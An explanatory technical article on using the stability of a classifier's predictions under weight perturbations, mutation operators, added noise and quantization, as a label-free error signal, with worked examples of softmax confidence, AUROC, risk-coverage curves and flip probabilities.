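# Weight-perturbation stability as a signal of neural network misclassification

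## Classifiers, their mistakes, and how an error signal is judged

Slightly changing the weights of a trained neural network can change some of its predictions. The premise of weight-perturbation stability is that these predictions are more often wrong than the ones that stay the same. The network is a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or bird. Its weights are the numbers, usually millions of them, that training adjusted until the program's answers mostly matched the labels people had given to example images. A weight perturbation is a small change to these numbers without retraining.

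If the premise holds, it yields an error signal that needs no labels. Nobody labels the images that arrive once a classifier is in use, so the system has to catch its own errors without the right answers. With a good signal, it can abstain on a doubtful input or pass it on. In *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness*, Wu, Michel and Briot (2019) suggest passing such inputs to a specialist in medical diagnosis or malware detection, a laser range sensor in a self-driving car, or a larger, slower network that backs up a small, fast one. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a classifier of cervical cell samples that keeps its most confident predictions and defers the rest.

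The premise came from security research. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) wanted to detect adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a network predict the wrong class. They observed that small random weight changes altered the predictions on these inputs much more often than on correctly classified inputs. Ordinary mistakes, meaning wrong predictions on unaltered inputs, were sensitive too. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), from the same group, had earlier perturbed the inputs instead of the weights in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*. Wu and colleagues then stated the premise as a general claim about wrong predictions.

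### From weights to a predicted class

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. The last layer turns the final set of internal numbers, the features, into one raw score per class (the technical literature calls these scores logits). The softmax function then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In the standard formulation, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, set out, a network with K classes and raw scores z_1 to z_K gives class k the probability

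p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

and predicts the class with the highest probability. That is always the class with the highest raw score as well.

A classifier might give a picture raw scores of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for bird. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, so the classifier predicts "cat".

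The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest raw scores, here 3 − 2 = 1. The highest probability is exp(margin) times the second-highest, about 2.7 times in this case. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where they tie for the highest score, making the margin zero. The network predicts cat on one side of the boundary and dog on the other. The raw scores depend on the weights, so a weight perturbation shifts the boundary, and an input close to it can end up on the other side.

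Two confidence scores come directly from the probabilities. One is the highest probability, which is 0.705 for the cat picture. The other is the entropy, −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K), which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, so high entropy means low confidence. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes have equal probability. The cat picture has an entropy of 0.71 out of a possible 1.10.

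With only two classes, the highest probability, the entropy and the margin all rank inputs in the same order. With more classes the orders can differ, though often not by much. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On the 10,000 test images, the rank correlation between the highest probability and the entropy rounded to 1.000. Both scores take almost no extra computation, because the network already computes the probabilities to make its prediction.

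### Why a confident prediction can be wrong

The softmax does not guarantee that a prediction with probability 0.95 has a 95% chance of being right. Tripling the three raw scores in the example to 9, 6 and 0 keeps their order but raises the probability of "cat" from 0.705 to 0.95. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes high-confidence errors to the softmax's exponential, which turns small additions to the raw scores into large changes in probability. Training also tends to push the scores apart, because the usual training objective keeps improving as the probability of the labelled class approaches 1. The raw scores can therefore keep growing after the network classifies its training images correctly.

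The softmax also divides all the probability among the listed classes, even when none of them fits. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

Measurements on real images show the same overconfidence. For Gogulapati's network, the highest probability averaged 0.981 on 1,000 images kept out of training, while accuracy on them was 92.4%. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong predictions had an average probability of 86% on handwritten digits, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes. Wu and colleagues show a more extreme case, a photograph of an orange that their network labelled "matchstick" with a probability of 0.991, so a rule that accepts every prediction above 0.99 would accept this error.

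Some confident errors may come from the data rather than the network. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) examined the most confident failures of two methods on CIFAR-10 and found images that were highly ambiguous or mislabelled. This affects any measurement of error detection, because a signal that doesn't flag such an image scores lower even if the prediction was sensible.

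### Recall and AUROC

An error score is a number that should be higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. The simplest example is one minus the highest probability. The system flags every prediction that scores above a chosen threshold. Recall on wrong predictions is the share of them that the system flags, and recall on correct predictions is the share of them that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold can only raise recall on wrong predictions and lower recall on correct ones, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

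Suppose a network makes five predictions. The two wrong ones have error scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and the three correct ones have 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0. A threshold of 0.5 flags one wrong prediction and no correct ones, so recall is 0.5 on wrong predictions and 1 on correct ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 flags both wrong predictions and the correct one at 0.3, so recall rises to 1 on wrong predictions and falls to 0.67 on correct ones.

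The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on wrong predictions against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. The five predictions, two wrong and three correct, make six pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction. The wrong prediction at 0.6 scores above all three correct ones, and the wrong prediction at 0.2 scores above those at 0.1 and 0.0 but below the one at 0.3. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every wrong prediction above every correct one give 1.

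Because AUROC depends only on order, a badly overconfident network can still rank its own errors well. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.93 for the highest probability on CIFAR-10, using a network whose wrong predictions averaged 80% confidence. An error signal needs good ranking, which is separate from calibration. A network is calibrated if its probabilities match its hit rate, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that popular ways of improving calibration often make errors harder to pick out. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly softened labels, cut AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.90 to 0.81 for a 110-layer network.

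An error signal with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because correct predictions usually far outnumber wrong ones. Gogulapati's network made 708 errors on 10,000 test images, and using its highest class probability as the error signal gave an AUROC of 0.923. Rejecting the 1,000 least confident predictions removed 425 of the errors (60%), but also 575 correct predictions.

### The risk-coverage curve

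For a system that can abstain, the practical question is how many errors remain among the predictions it accepts. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Accepting the five predictions above one by one, starting with the lowest error score, gives these values:

| Error score of the last accepted prediction | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk |
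|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | correct | 20% | 0 |
| 0.1 | correct | 40% | 0 |
| 0.2 | wrong | 60% | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | correct | 80% | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | wrong | 100% | 0.40 |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is calculated here as the average of the five risks, about 0.20, and lower is better. Even a perfect ranking would score 0.13, because two of the five predictions are wrong. AURC therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.

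*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommended AURC because some error-detection methods alter the classifier itself, and a method that adds a batch of easily spotted mistakes can gain AUROC while making the system worse. Two years later, Traub and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, found that AURC gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. For example, suppose two methods each rank five predictions from most to least trusted. The order correct, wrong, correct, correct, wrong and the order correct, correct, wrong, wrong, correct both have an AUROC of 0.67, but the first has a worse AURC (0.30 versus 0.25) because one of its errors is ranked second.

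As a replacement Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC, which counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs instead of accepted inputs only. For a classifier with accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

The formula also shows that AUROC alone is enough to compare scores on the same network. A stability score does not change the original network's predictions, so accuracy is the same for every score, and AUROC and AUGRC must rank the scores identically. Comparing AUROC values from different networks is riskier, because each network makes its own set of mistakes, and some sets are easier to detect than others.

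### Beating the free score, or adding to it

Confidence requires no extra computation, so a new error signal is worth having only if it ranks errors better than confidence does or improves the ranking when combined with confidence. An AUROC of 0.9 alone is not enough to establish either.

Confidence is a stronger baseline than its reputation suggests. Jaeger and colleagues compared published detection methods on wildlife photographs, tissue slides, everyday objects and digits, including corrupted images and images from classes absent in training. None of the methods beat the simple softmax baseline across the whole range, although some did better on images from new classes. The study also found that at the usual 32-bit precision, many high probabilities round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. For one very accurate network on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC of the highest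 probability from 0.86 to 0.95. A new signal may therefore outperform the 32-bit baseline only because of this rounding.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that confidence, the highest probability a network assigns to any class, reduces all of the network's features to one number. In a widely used image network with 768 features, small movements in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave that number almost unchanged. A second signal could use the information that confidence leaves out, but that information may have nothing to do with errors, and much of it turned out to be redundant. Comparing an image's features with those of its predicted class, instead of with the whole training set, improved AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the feature signal was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the highest probability.

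Shin and Kim built a combined detector that outperformed confidence. Its gains were largest where confidence ranked errors poorly. Averaged over 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images, AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 on one of the weaker networks, but only from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on one of the stronger ones.

Adding a second signal can even make error detection worse. Gogulapati measured how far each image's features lay from the average for its predicted class, and this distance had an AUROC of 0.822 on its own. A combination of highest probability and entropy reached 0.924, but adding the distance lowered it to 0.881. The 5,000 most trusted predictions included 8 errors when ranked by entropy alone and 34 when ranked by the three-part combination. The result comes from a single training run, and the simple formula that combined the signals may be partly responsible, as Gogulapati acknowledges.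 The distance took little extra computation because it reused features the network had already produced, whereas a stability score needs another run of the network for every perturbed copy.

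## How weights are perturbed and how stability is scored

The usefulness of those extra runs depends on the rule for changing the weights and the score that summarizes the copies' answers. The rules come from software testing, where programmers judge a set of tests by planting small faults in a program, such as turning a plus into a minus, and counting how many of the faulty versions fail at least one test. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to neural networks and defined eight mutation operators, which are fixed rules for making perturbed copies of a trained network.

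Wang and colleagues used four of the eight to detect adversarial inputs, because the other four did not suit the architecture of their networks. None of the four requires training. The alternative is to plant the fault in the training data or training program and retrain the network. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, note that retraining gives more realistic faults but takes far longer, with one such analysis of a small network for handwritten digits taking more than 123 hours.

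### The four mutation operators

A neuron is one unit of a layer, with its own incoming weights and weighted sum. The mutation rate is the share of neurons, or of individual weights, that an operator changes. Wang and colleagues' digit network had 236 neurons, so a rate of 0.01 means changing 3 of them, rounding up. Their network for the CIFAR-10 photographs had 7,914 neurons, so a rate of 0.003 means changing 24.

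Gaussian fuzzing works on single weights. For each layer, the algorithm computes the mean and standard deviation of all the weights, then replaces each selected weight with a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The new value does not depend on the old one, although the name suggests a little added noise. If a layer's weights have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, a selected weight of 0.30 will most likely end up between −0.1 and 0.1. Large weights, which matter most to a neuron's sum, therefore tend to become much smaller when selected. Ma and colleagues had used the same name for a gentler rule, which draws the new value from a normal distribution centred on the old weight, so results for "Gaussian fuzzing" from different papers may not be comparable.

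Neuron activation inverse multiplies all the weights of a selected neuron by −1, which reverses the sign of its weighted sum. ReLU, the most common non-linear function, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the changed neuron activates only on inputs that did not activate it before. For example, an input that gives a sum of 2 in the original network produces an output of 2 there and 0 in the copy, while one that gives a sum of −3 produces 0 in the original and 3 in the copy.

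Weight shuffling randomly reorders the incoming weights of a selected neuron. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and receives the inputs 4, 1 and 0. Its weighted sum is 1.8. If the shuffle reorders the weights to 0.1, 0.5 and −0.2, the sum falls to 0.9.

Neuron switch exchanges the weights of selected neurons within a layer. The next layer then multiplies one neuron's output by a weight trained for another neuron's. A switch needs at least two selected neurons in the same layer. At a rate of 0.003, a layer of 300 neurons has only one, which is probably why that rate yielded no copies of the photograph network.

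These operators remain in use. *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (2026) uses Gaussian fuzzing, activation inverse, weight shuffling and an operator that disconnects a neuron from the next layer. By default, it changes 1% of the neurons. It does not remove whole layers, because earlier studies suggest that doing so mostly produces copies so damaged that any test detects them.

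### The 90% rule and the meaning of "small"

None of these changes is small for a single weight. Reversing a sign, for example, moves the weight by twice its own size. Wang and colleagues instead judged size by the effect on accuracy, keeping a copy only if it retained at least 90% of the original network's accuracy on the labelled test images. The minimum accuracy was 88.5% for copies of the digit network, which scored 98.3% itself, and 81.5% for copies of the photograph network, which scored 90.5%. They collected 500 passing copies for each operator and mutation rate.

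It makes sense to filter mutated copies by error rate because the mutation rate alone doesn't reliably predict how badly a network will be damaged. Ma and colleagues changed 1% of the weights or neurons in three networks and tested the copies on images that the originals had classified correctly. The copies' average error rate was 1.6% for one network that classifies digits, 4.4% for another and 11.5% for a network that classifies photographs. They discarded any copy with an error rate above 20%.

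The 90% rule has a side effect that matters for the premise. Let a be the original network's accuracy, f the share of its correct predictions that a copy changes, and g the share of its wrong predictions that the copy turns into right ones. The copy's accuracy is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g, and it passes if this is at least 0.9a, which means

f ≤ 0.1 + g(1 − a)/a

For the photograph network, a perturbed copy that corrects a fifth of the errors can change at most 12% of the correct predictions. The selection rule doesn't limit how many wrong predictions a copy changes, because replacing one wrong class with another doesn't affect accuracy. Part of any gap in stability between correct and wrong predictions may therefore come from how copies are selected. The rule alone doesn't create a gap, since a copy that changes 10% of both the correct and the wrong predictions also passes.

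It also means that the method does need some labelled data, but only once, before the system is used. Most of the computing is also done then. Wang and colleagues took 16 seconds on average to produce one acceptable copy of the photograph network with activation inverse, so 500 copies take about 2.2 hours. Running an image through one copy took about 0.3 milliseconds, or 0.15 seconds for all 500 in turn.

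### Added noise and rounding

Unlike the mutation operators, which make large changes to a few weights, additive Gaussian noise changes every weight slightly. Each weight w becomes w + ε in the copy, where ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation that the experimenter chooses.

That standard deviation has to suit the layer. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. Noise of a fixed size, however, becomes ten times weaker relative to the first layer's weights and ten times stronger relative to the second's. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) scales the noise to the standard deviation of each layer's weights, arguing that noise of one size may be too weak to disturb the deep layers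 and too strong for the sensitive early ones. An older experiment by Cheney and colleagues, summarised in *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), supports the claim about early layers, since noise there reduced a network's accuracy more than noise in later layers did. Wang and colleagues' version of Gaussian fuzzing also adapts to each layer, because it takes the spread of the noise from the layer itself.

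Rounding the weights to fewer bits is also a perturbation, and one that many people apply anyway. It lets a language model fit on an ordinary computer. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, let an 8-bit copy of a small language model answer multiple-choice questions and used copies with 3 to 6 bits to check the answers. Their procedure divides the weights into groups of 32 to 256 and rounds each group separately. With b bits, a group can hold 2^b different values, spaced evenly from its smallest weight, min, to its largest, max:

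- step size: s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)
- code: q = (w − min) / s, rounded to the nearest whole number
- restored weight: q × s + min

For example, with 2 bits, each weight in a group of four can take one of four values. If the smallest weight is −0.30 and the largest is 0.60, the step between values is 0.90 / 3 = 0.30.

| Original weight | (w − min) / s | Code | Restored weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
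| −0.30 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.07 | 1.23 | 1 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| 0.20 | 1.67 | 2 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 0.60 | 3.00 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

With 3 bits, the step shrinks to 0.129, and the two middle weights become 0.086 and 0.214, each changing by less than 0.02. Each additional bit roughly halves the largest possible error.

Rounding always gives the same result, so each choice of bits and group size yields only one copy, while random noise can yield any number. Khan and T also made copies with random noise of matched size to test whether rounding is special. In the example, the root-mean-square change from rounding is 0.061, so the matching noise would have a standard deviation of 0.061.

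### Label changes, graded scores and divergence

The simplest stability score is the label change rate, LCR. For an input x, an original network f and n perturbed copies f_1 to f_n,

LCR(x) = (number of copies with f_i(x) ≠ f(x)) / n

In the software-testing definition that Ahmed and colleagues use, an input "kills" a mutant if the original network classifies the input correctly and the mutant does not. Checking this requires the true label. LCR compares the mutant's prediction only with the original network's, so it works on unlabelled inputs.

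Khan and T also used two scores that take the probabilities into account. Let y be the original network's answer, p its class probabilities and p_i those of copy i. The graded score is 1 − p_i[y], one minus the probability that the copy gives to the original answer. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are over all classes. With H for entropy and m for the average of p and p_i, it is

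JSD = H(m) − (H(p) + H(p_i)) / 2

It is 0 if the two agree completely and at most ln 2, about 0.693. With several copies, one can average either score.

The cat picture from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.705 for cat, 0.260 for dog and 0.035 for bird, can serve as the input. Here are five imaginary copies:

| Copy | Cat | Dog | Bird | Label change | Graded score | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
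| 1 | 0.700 | 0.260 | 0.040 | no | 0.300 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.470 | 0.020 | no | 0.490 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.470 | 0.510 | 0.020 | yes | 0.530 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.930 | 0.020 | yes | 0.950 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.705 | 0.035 | 0.260 | no | 0.295 | 0.097 |

Two of the five labels change, so LCR is 0.4. The average graded score is 0.513 and the average divergence 0.085.

LCR discards much of the difference between these copies. It counts copy 2 as stable and copy 3 as a change, although their outputs are almost the same. It counts copies 3 and 4 the same, although copy 3 gives "cat" and "dog" similar probabilities and copy 4 gives "cat" very little. The graded score distinguishes all three. It ignores the change in copy 5, which swaps the probabilities of "dog" and "bird" and leaves that of "cat" unchanged. Copy 5's divergence is nearly three times that of copy 3, even though only copy 3 changed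 the answer. Whether shifts among the losing classes are related to errors has to be tested empirically.

The graded score also has a weakness, because it partly measures the original network's confidence. Copy 1 barely differs from the original network but still scores 0.300, because the original gave "cat" a probability of only 0.705. For a very mild perturbation, the graded score is one minus the confidence, so it will rank errors about as well as confidence does without measuring any instability. Khan and T describe it as behaving like a second confidence reading. Subtracting the copy's probability for "cat" from the original's would isolate the change caused by the perturbation.

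Tracking only the highest probability, whichever class has it, is riskier because it can miss a change in the predicted class. Kalita and Singh (2026) use such a measure for altered images in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* and point out that it records zero change if the answer goes from cat at 0.705 to dog at 0.705.

All of these scores require the size of the perturbation to be fixed beforehand. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) instead raises the noise step by step and records the level, called the escape noise, at which the network keeps its original answer in at most half of the runs. The noise is added to the values passed between layers rather than to the weights, and this choice seems to matter. When networks were trained on photographs with more and more randomly assigned labels, the average escape noise fell steadily, but noise on the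 weights showed no consistent pattern.

### How many copies it takes

LCR is an estimate. Behind it stands a true rate r, the share of label changes among all the copies that the operator could produce. If the copies are independent random draws, the standard error of the estimate from n copies is

√(r(1 − r) / n)

For a true rate of 0.2, the standard error is 0.04 with 100 copies and 0.018 with 500. With 100 copies, an input with a true rate of 0.2 will often have a measured rate anywhere from 0.16 to 0.24, which makes it hard to distinguish from an input with a true rate of 0.25. Published averages look much more precise because they pool about a thousand inputs, but a detector has to judge each input individually.

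The estimate is coarsest for stable inputs. An input with a true rate of 0.01 has a 37% chance of showing no label change in 100 copies, and one with a true rate of 0.001 has a 90% chance. If neither input changes label, both get an LCR of zero and no threshold can separate them. The graded score avoids most such ties because it also measures small losses of probability when the label stays the same.

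Most systems would make the copies once and reuse them for every input. That saves time, but the errors are no longer independent across inputs, because one badly damaged copy raises the LCR of many inputs.

Wang and colleagues used a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is clear, instead of a fixed number of copies. They set a threshold for LCR and, after each copy, compared how likely the results so far would be if the true rate were 10% below the threshold or 10% above it. For activation inverse on the digit network at a mutation rate of 0.05, the strictest threshold was 0.044, just above the average LCR of correct predictions. At that threshold, each label change multiplies the ratio of the first likelihood to the second by 0.82, and each unchanged label multiplies it by 1.009. With their error limits of 5%, the test flags the input when the ratio falls to 0.053 and accepts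 it when the ratio reaches 19. An input that changes label on every copy therefore needs only 15 copies, while one that never changes needs 320. The test saves the most copies on inputs that are rare in ordinary use, and stable, correctly classified inputs still need many.

### Input stability, flat minima and fault tolerance

Weight stability is easy to confuse with stability under changes to the input. In their earlier method, Wang and colleagues computed the same ratio from up to a thousand altered versions of each image, and suggested changes such as different lighting or a covered rectangle. Kalita and Singh apply six mild operations, including a slight rotation, blur and JPEG compression, and record the share that leaves the predicted label unchanged. These methods need no access to the weights, but altering an image can hide what the network should recognise. Perturbing the weights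 doesn't change the image, so its correct label stays the same.

Changing a network's input and changing its weights are mathematically related. If a neuron multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2, raising either the input to 3.3 or the weight to 2.2 increases the result from 6 to 6.6. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) extends this to deep networks, where a small change to the input has approximately the same effect as some change to the last block of weights. But the matching weight change is different for every input, whereas a perturbed copy of the network applies the same change to all inputs. Input changes are also more restricted because, as Ren and colleagues point out, they can only produce internal states that the earlier layers can generate from some nearby input. A prediction can therefore be stable under one kind of change and unstable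 under the other.

Flatness also concerns small weight changes. A network sits in a flat minimum if its training loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the labels on average over the training data, barely rises when the weights change slightly. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) connects flatness with robustness to weight changes, but flatness is a single number for the whole network, and calculating it requires labels. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the average can also hide what happens to individual inputs. If the loss rises by 5 on one image out of 10,000 and doesn't change on the rest, the average rises by only 0.0005, so the network looks flat even though its prediction on that image may have collapsed.

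Liew and colleagues measure flatness for a single answer. They treat the language model's own answer as if it were the correct label and estimate how sharply the loss for that answer curves around the trained weights. This measure is closely related to a stability score because it needs no true label and varies from input to input.

Research on fault tolerance also perturbs weights, but to find out whether predictions survive when chips corrupt the stored weights through analog imperfections or flipped bits. Zubair and colleagues give each affected weight an interval of possible values, compute a set that contains every output the network could then produce, and check whether the correct class scores highest throughout that set. Passing the check guarantees a correct prediction even in the worst case, whereas LCR measures how often the prediction changes under random perturbations. An image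 can therefore fail the check because of a single combination of weights and still have an LCR near zero. A perfectly fault-tolerant network would never change an answer, right or wrong, so its LCR would be zero for every image and useless as an error signal.

### How large the perturbation should be

A label changes only if the perturbation shifts the raw scores far enough to close the margin. Kalita and Singh showed that when the label changes, the margin is at most the absolute shift in the winning class's score plus the largest absolute shift in any other class's score. They proved this for altered images, but the proof uses only the raw scores before and after the change, so it also holds for altered weights. The cat picture has raw scores of 3 for cat and 2 for dog, a margin of 1. A perturbed copy that lowers cat by 0.4 and raises dog by 0.5 still classifies the picture as a cat, with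 scores of 2.6 and 2.5. If dog rises by 0.7 instead, its score is 2.7 and the label changes to dog.

When the perturbation is too small, the shifts stay below nearly every margin and almost no labels change, as in Wang and colleagues' tests of neuron switch on photographs. At a mutation rate of 0.005, correct predictions changed label in 0.02% of the copies and wrong ones in 0.3%. A wrong prediction therefore changed an average of 1.5 times in 500 copies, too few to rank the inputs reliably. At a rate of 0.007, the figures rose to 0.94% and 10.1%, which made the score usable.

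Too large a perturbation produces a different and worse network. At a mutation rate of 1, Gaussian fuzzing would redraw every weight and erase what the network had learned. Its answers would agree with the original's mostly by chance, about one time in ten with ten classes, and right and wrong predictions would change equally often. Ren and colleagues proved that as noise between the layers grows, it outweighs the part of the raw scores that depends on the input, until the predictions no longer depend on the input. Heavy damage can make a score misleading well before such extremes. Khan and T found some language-model copies so rough that they disagreed most with the confident answers. The useful range lies between too small and too large a perturbation, and its position depends on the network, the operator and the layer. Finding it usually takes labelled examples, as the 90% rule does.

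A perturbed copy can also perform better than the original. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many random weight perturbations of large, well-trained language models improve performance on a given task, while such improvements are extremely rare in small models. Selecting the best copies and combining their answers by vote was competitive with standard methods of further training. When perturbing a large model changes its answer, the new answer may therefore be a correction.

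Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then obtained similar or larger gains on most reasoning tasks by adding random numbers to the model's raw scores and leaving the weights unchanged. Their analysis indicates that small weight perturbations act mainly by shifting these scores. Random numbers added independently of the input provide no information about errors beyond what the scores already contain. A small weight perturbation can add information about errors beyond the model's confidence only if the shifts it causes differ between right and wrong predictions with similar raw scores.

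## Why wrong predictions might be less stable, and where the argument fails

The usual argument for expecting wrong predictions to be less stable assumes that they lie nearer the decision boundary than correct ones. Small weight changes move the boundary a little, so inputs near it are the first to change label. Wrong predictions should therefore change label more often than correct ones.

Wang and colleagues proposed this argument to explain adversarial inputs. An attacker wants to alter an image as little as possible, so the altered image probably ends up just across the boundary. Wang and colleagues' definition of adversarial inputs also includes ordinary mistakes, but no attacker moved those towards the boundary. If they lie near it, there must be another reason.

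### The flip probability

A first-order approximation makes the argument precise. Let m be the margin between the predicted class and one rival class. The gradient g is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which the margin changes as that weight increases. If a perturbed copy adds noise ε_1, ε_2 and so on to the weights, its margin is approximately

m + g_1 ε_1 + g_2 ε_2 + …

Suppose the noise on each weight is an independent normal draw with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The total shift is then also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s|g|, where |g| is the length of the gradient, √(g_1² + g_2² + …). The label flips when the shift takes the margin below zero, so

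P(flip) ≈ Φ(−m / (s|g|))

Here Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below t. LCR estimates this probability by counting flips. With s = 0.01, four invented predictions give these values:

| Prediction | Margin m | Length of g | Flip probability | Expected flips in 500 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2 | 100 | 2.3% | 11 |
| Small margin | 0.5 | 100 | 31% | 154 |
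| Long gradient | 2 | 400 | 31% | 154 |
| Confident error | 4 | 100 | 0.003% | 0.02 |

To first order, the ratio m/|g| is the size of the smallest weight change that closes the margin, so a stability score measures how far the network's weights are from the nearest weights that would give a different answer. The prediction with the long gradient has four times the margin of the one with the small margin, but it flips just as often. Inputs with small margins therefore flip first only if the gradients are about equally long.

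If |g| were the same for every input, stability would rank predictions exactly as the margin does, and the margin is already available with every prediction. In this model, stability can add information beyond the margin only through |g|. It improves the ranking if, among predictions with equal margins, those with longer gradients are more often wrong. The boundary argument gives no reason to expect this. It explains why predictions with small margins should be wrong more often, which is already the reason for using confidence.

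Where the model's approximation holds, stability can be calculated with much less computation than running hundreds of perturbed copies. If the noise affects only the last layer, |g| is √2 times the length of the feature vector, because each raw score is a weighted sum of the features. One ordinary run then provides both the margin and the features. If the noise affects all layers, a single backward pass, the calculation that training performs for every image, gives the whole gradient and takes about as much computation as two more runs.

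The argument does not always hold with more than two classes, because each rival class has its own margin and gradient. The third-place class may overtake the winner more often than the second-place class does if the third-place class has a longer gradient. The sum of the flip probabilities for all the rivals is an upper limit on the probability that the prediction changes. The mutation operators depart further from the argument's assumptions, because their changes are large and do not average to zero. Activation inverse, for example, can shift a margin systematically in one direction.

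### Worst-case bounds on the margin

Wang and colleagues introduced the 90% accuracy rule to keep the boundary from moving too far. But accuracy is an average over the test images, so a copy can pass even if its boundary has moved a long way in a region with few test images.

*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much the margin for an individual input can change when every weight in a layer changes by up to ε. For the last layer, the bound is 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of the features, because the worst case lowers the winning class's score and raises the rival's, each by ε times that sum. If the margin is larger than the bound, no permitted change can reverse the order of the two classes.

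When an earlier layer changes, the error passes through all the layers after it. The bound is then the product of four quantities: ε, the total activation entering the changed layer, the most that the layers in between can each amplify the error, and the difference between the two classes' weights in the last layer. For a given pair of classes, only the activation depends on the input.

Worst-case bounds are much too cautious to predict label change rates. Suppose a network has 100 features, all equal to 1 for some image. If all 200 last-layer weights of the two classes moved by ε = 0.01 in the harmful direction, the margin would fall by 2, so the bound can't guarantee that an image with a margin of 1 keeps its label. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 shifts the same margin by a root-mean-square average of about 0.14, and the probability of a flip is less than one in a trillion.

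The bound does not depend on which answer is correct, so it guarantees the same stability for a wrong prediction with a margin of 4 as for a correct one with the same margin and features.

### How close wrong predictions are to the boundary

Geometry gives a reason to expect ordinary mistakes near the network's decision boundary. That boundary approximates the true one, and mistakes are the inputs between the two. Where the network has almost learned the right rule, the strip between the boundaries is thin, so every mistake in it is close to both. But the strip can be wide where the network has learned a different rule, and mistakes there can lie far from the network's boundary.

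*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) measured how far images of digits, images of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs were from a network's decision boundary. Calculating the exact distance is intractable, so the study used DeepFool, an attack that looks for a very small change to an image that alters the network's label. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of this simplified network and repeats the procedure until the actual network's label changes. Each step's length is the gap between two classes' outputs divided by the length of that gap's gradient with respect to the pixels. This is the pixel counterpart of m/|g|.

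Wrongly classified images were on average significantly closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones, and the boundary moved closer to them as training went on. Both findings held in adversarial training too, where the training data includes images altered to fool the network, in order to make it more robust. In standard training, the boundary moved closer to images in general, even late in training when the error rate was low.

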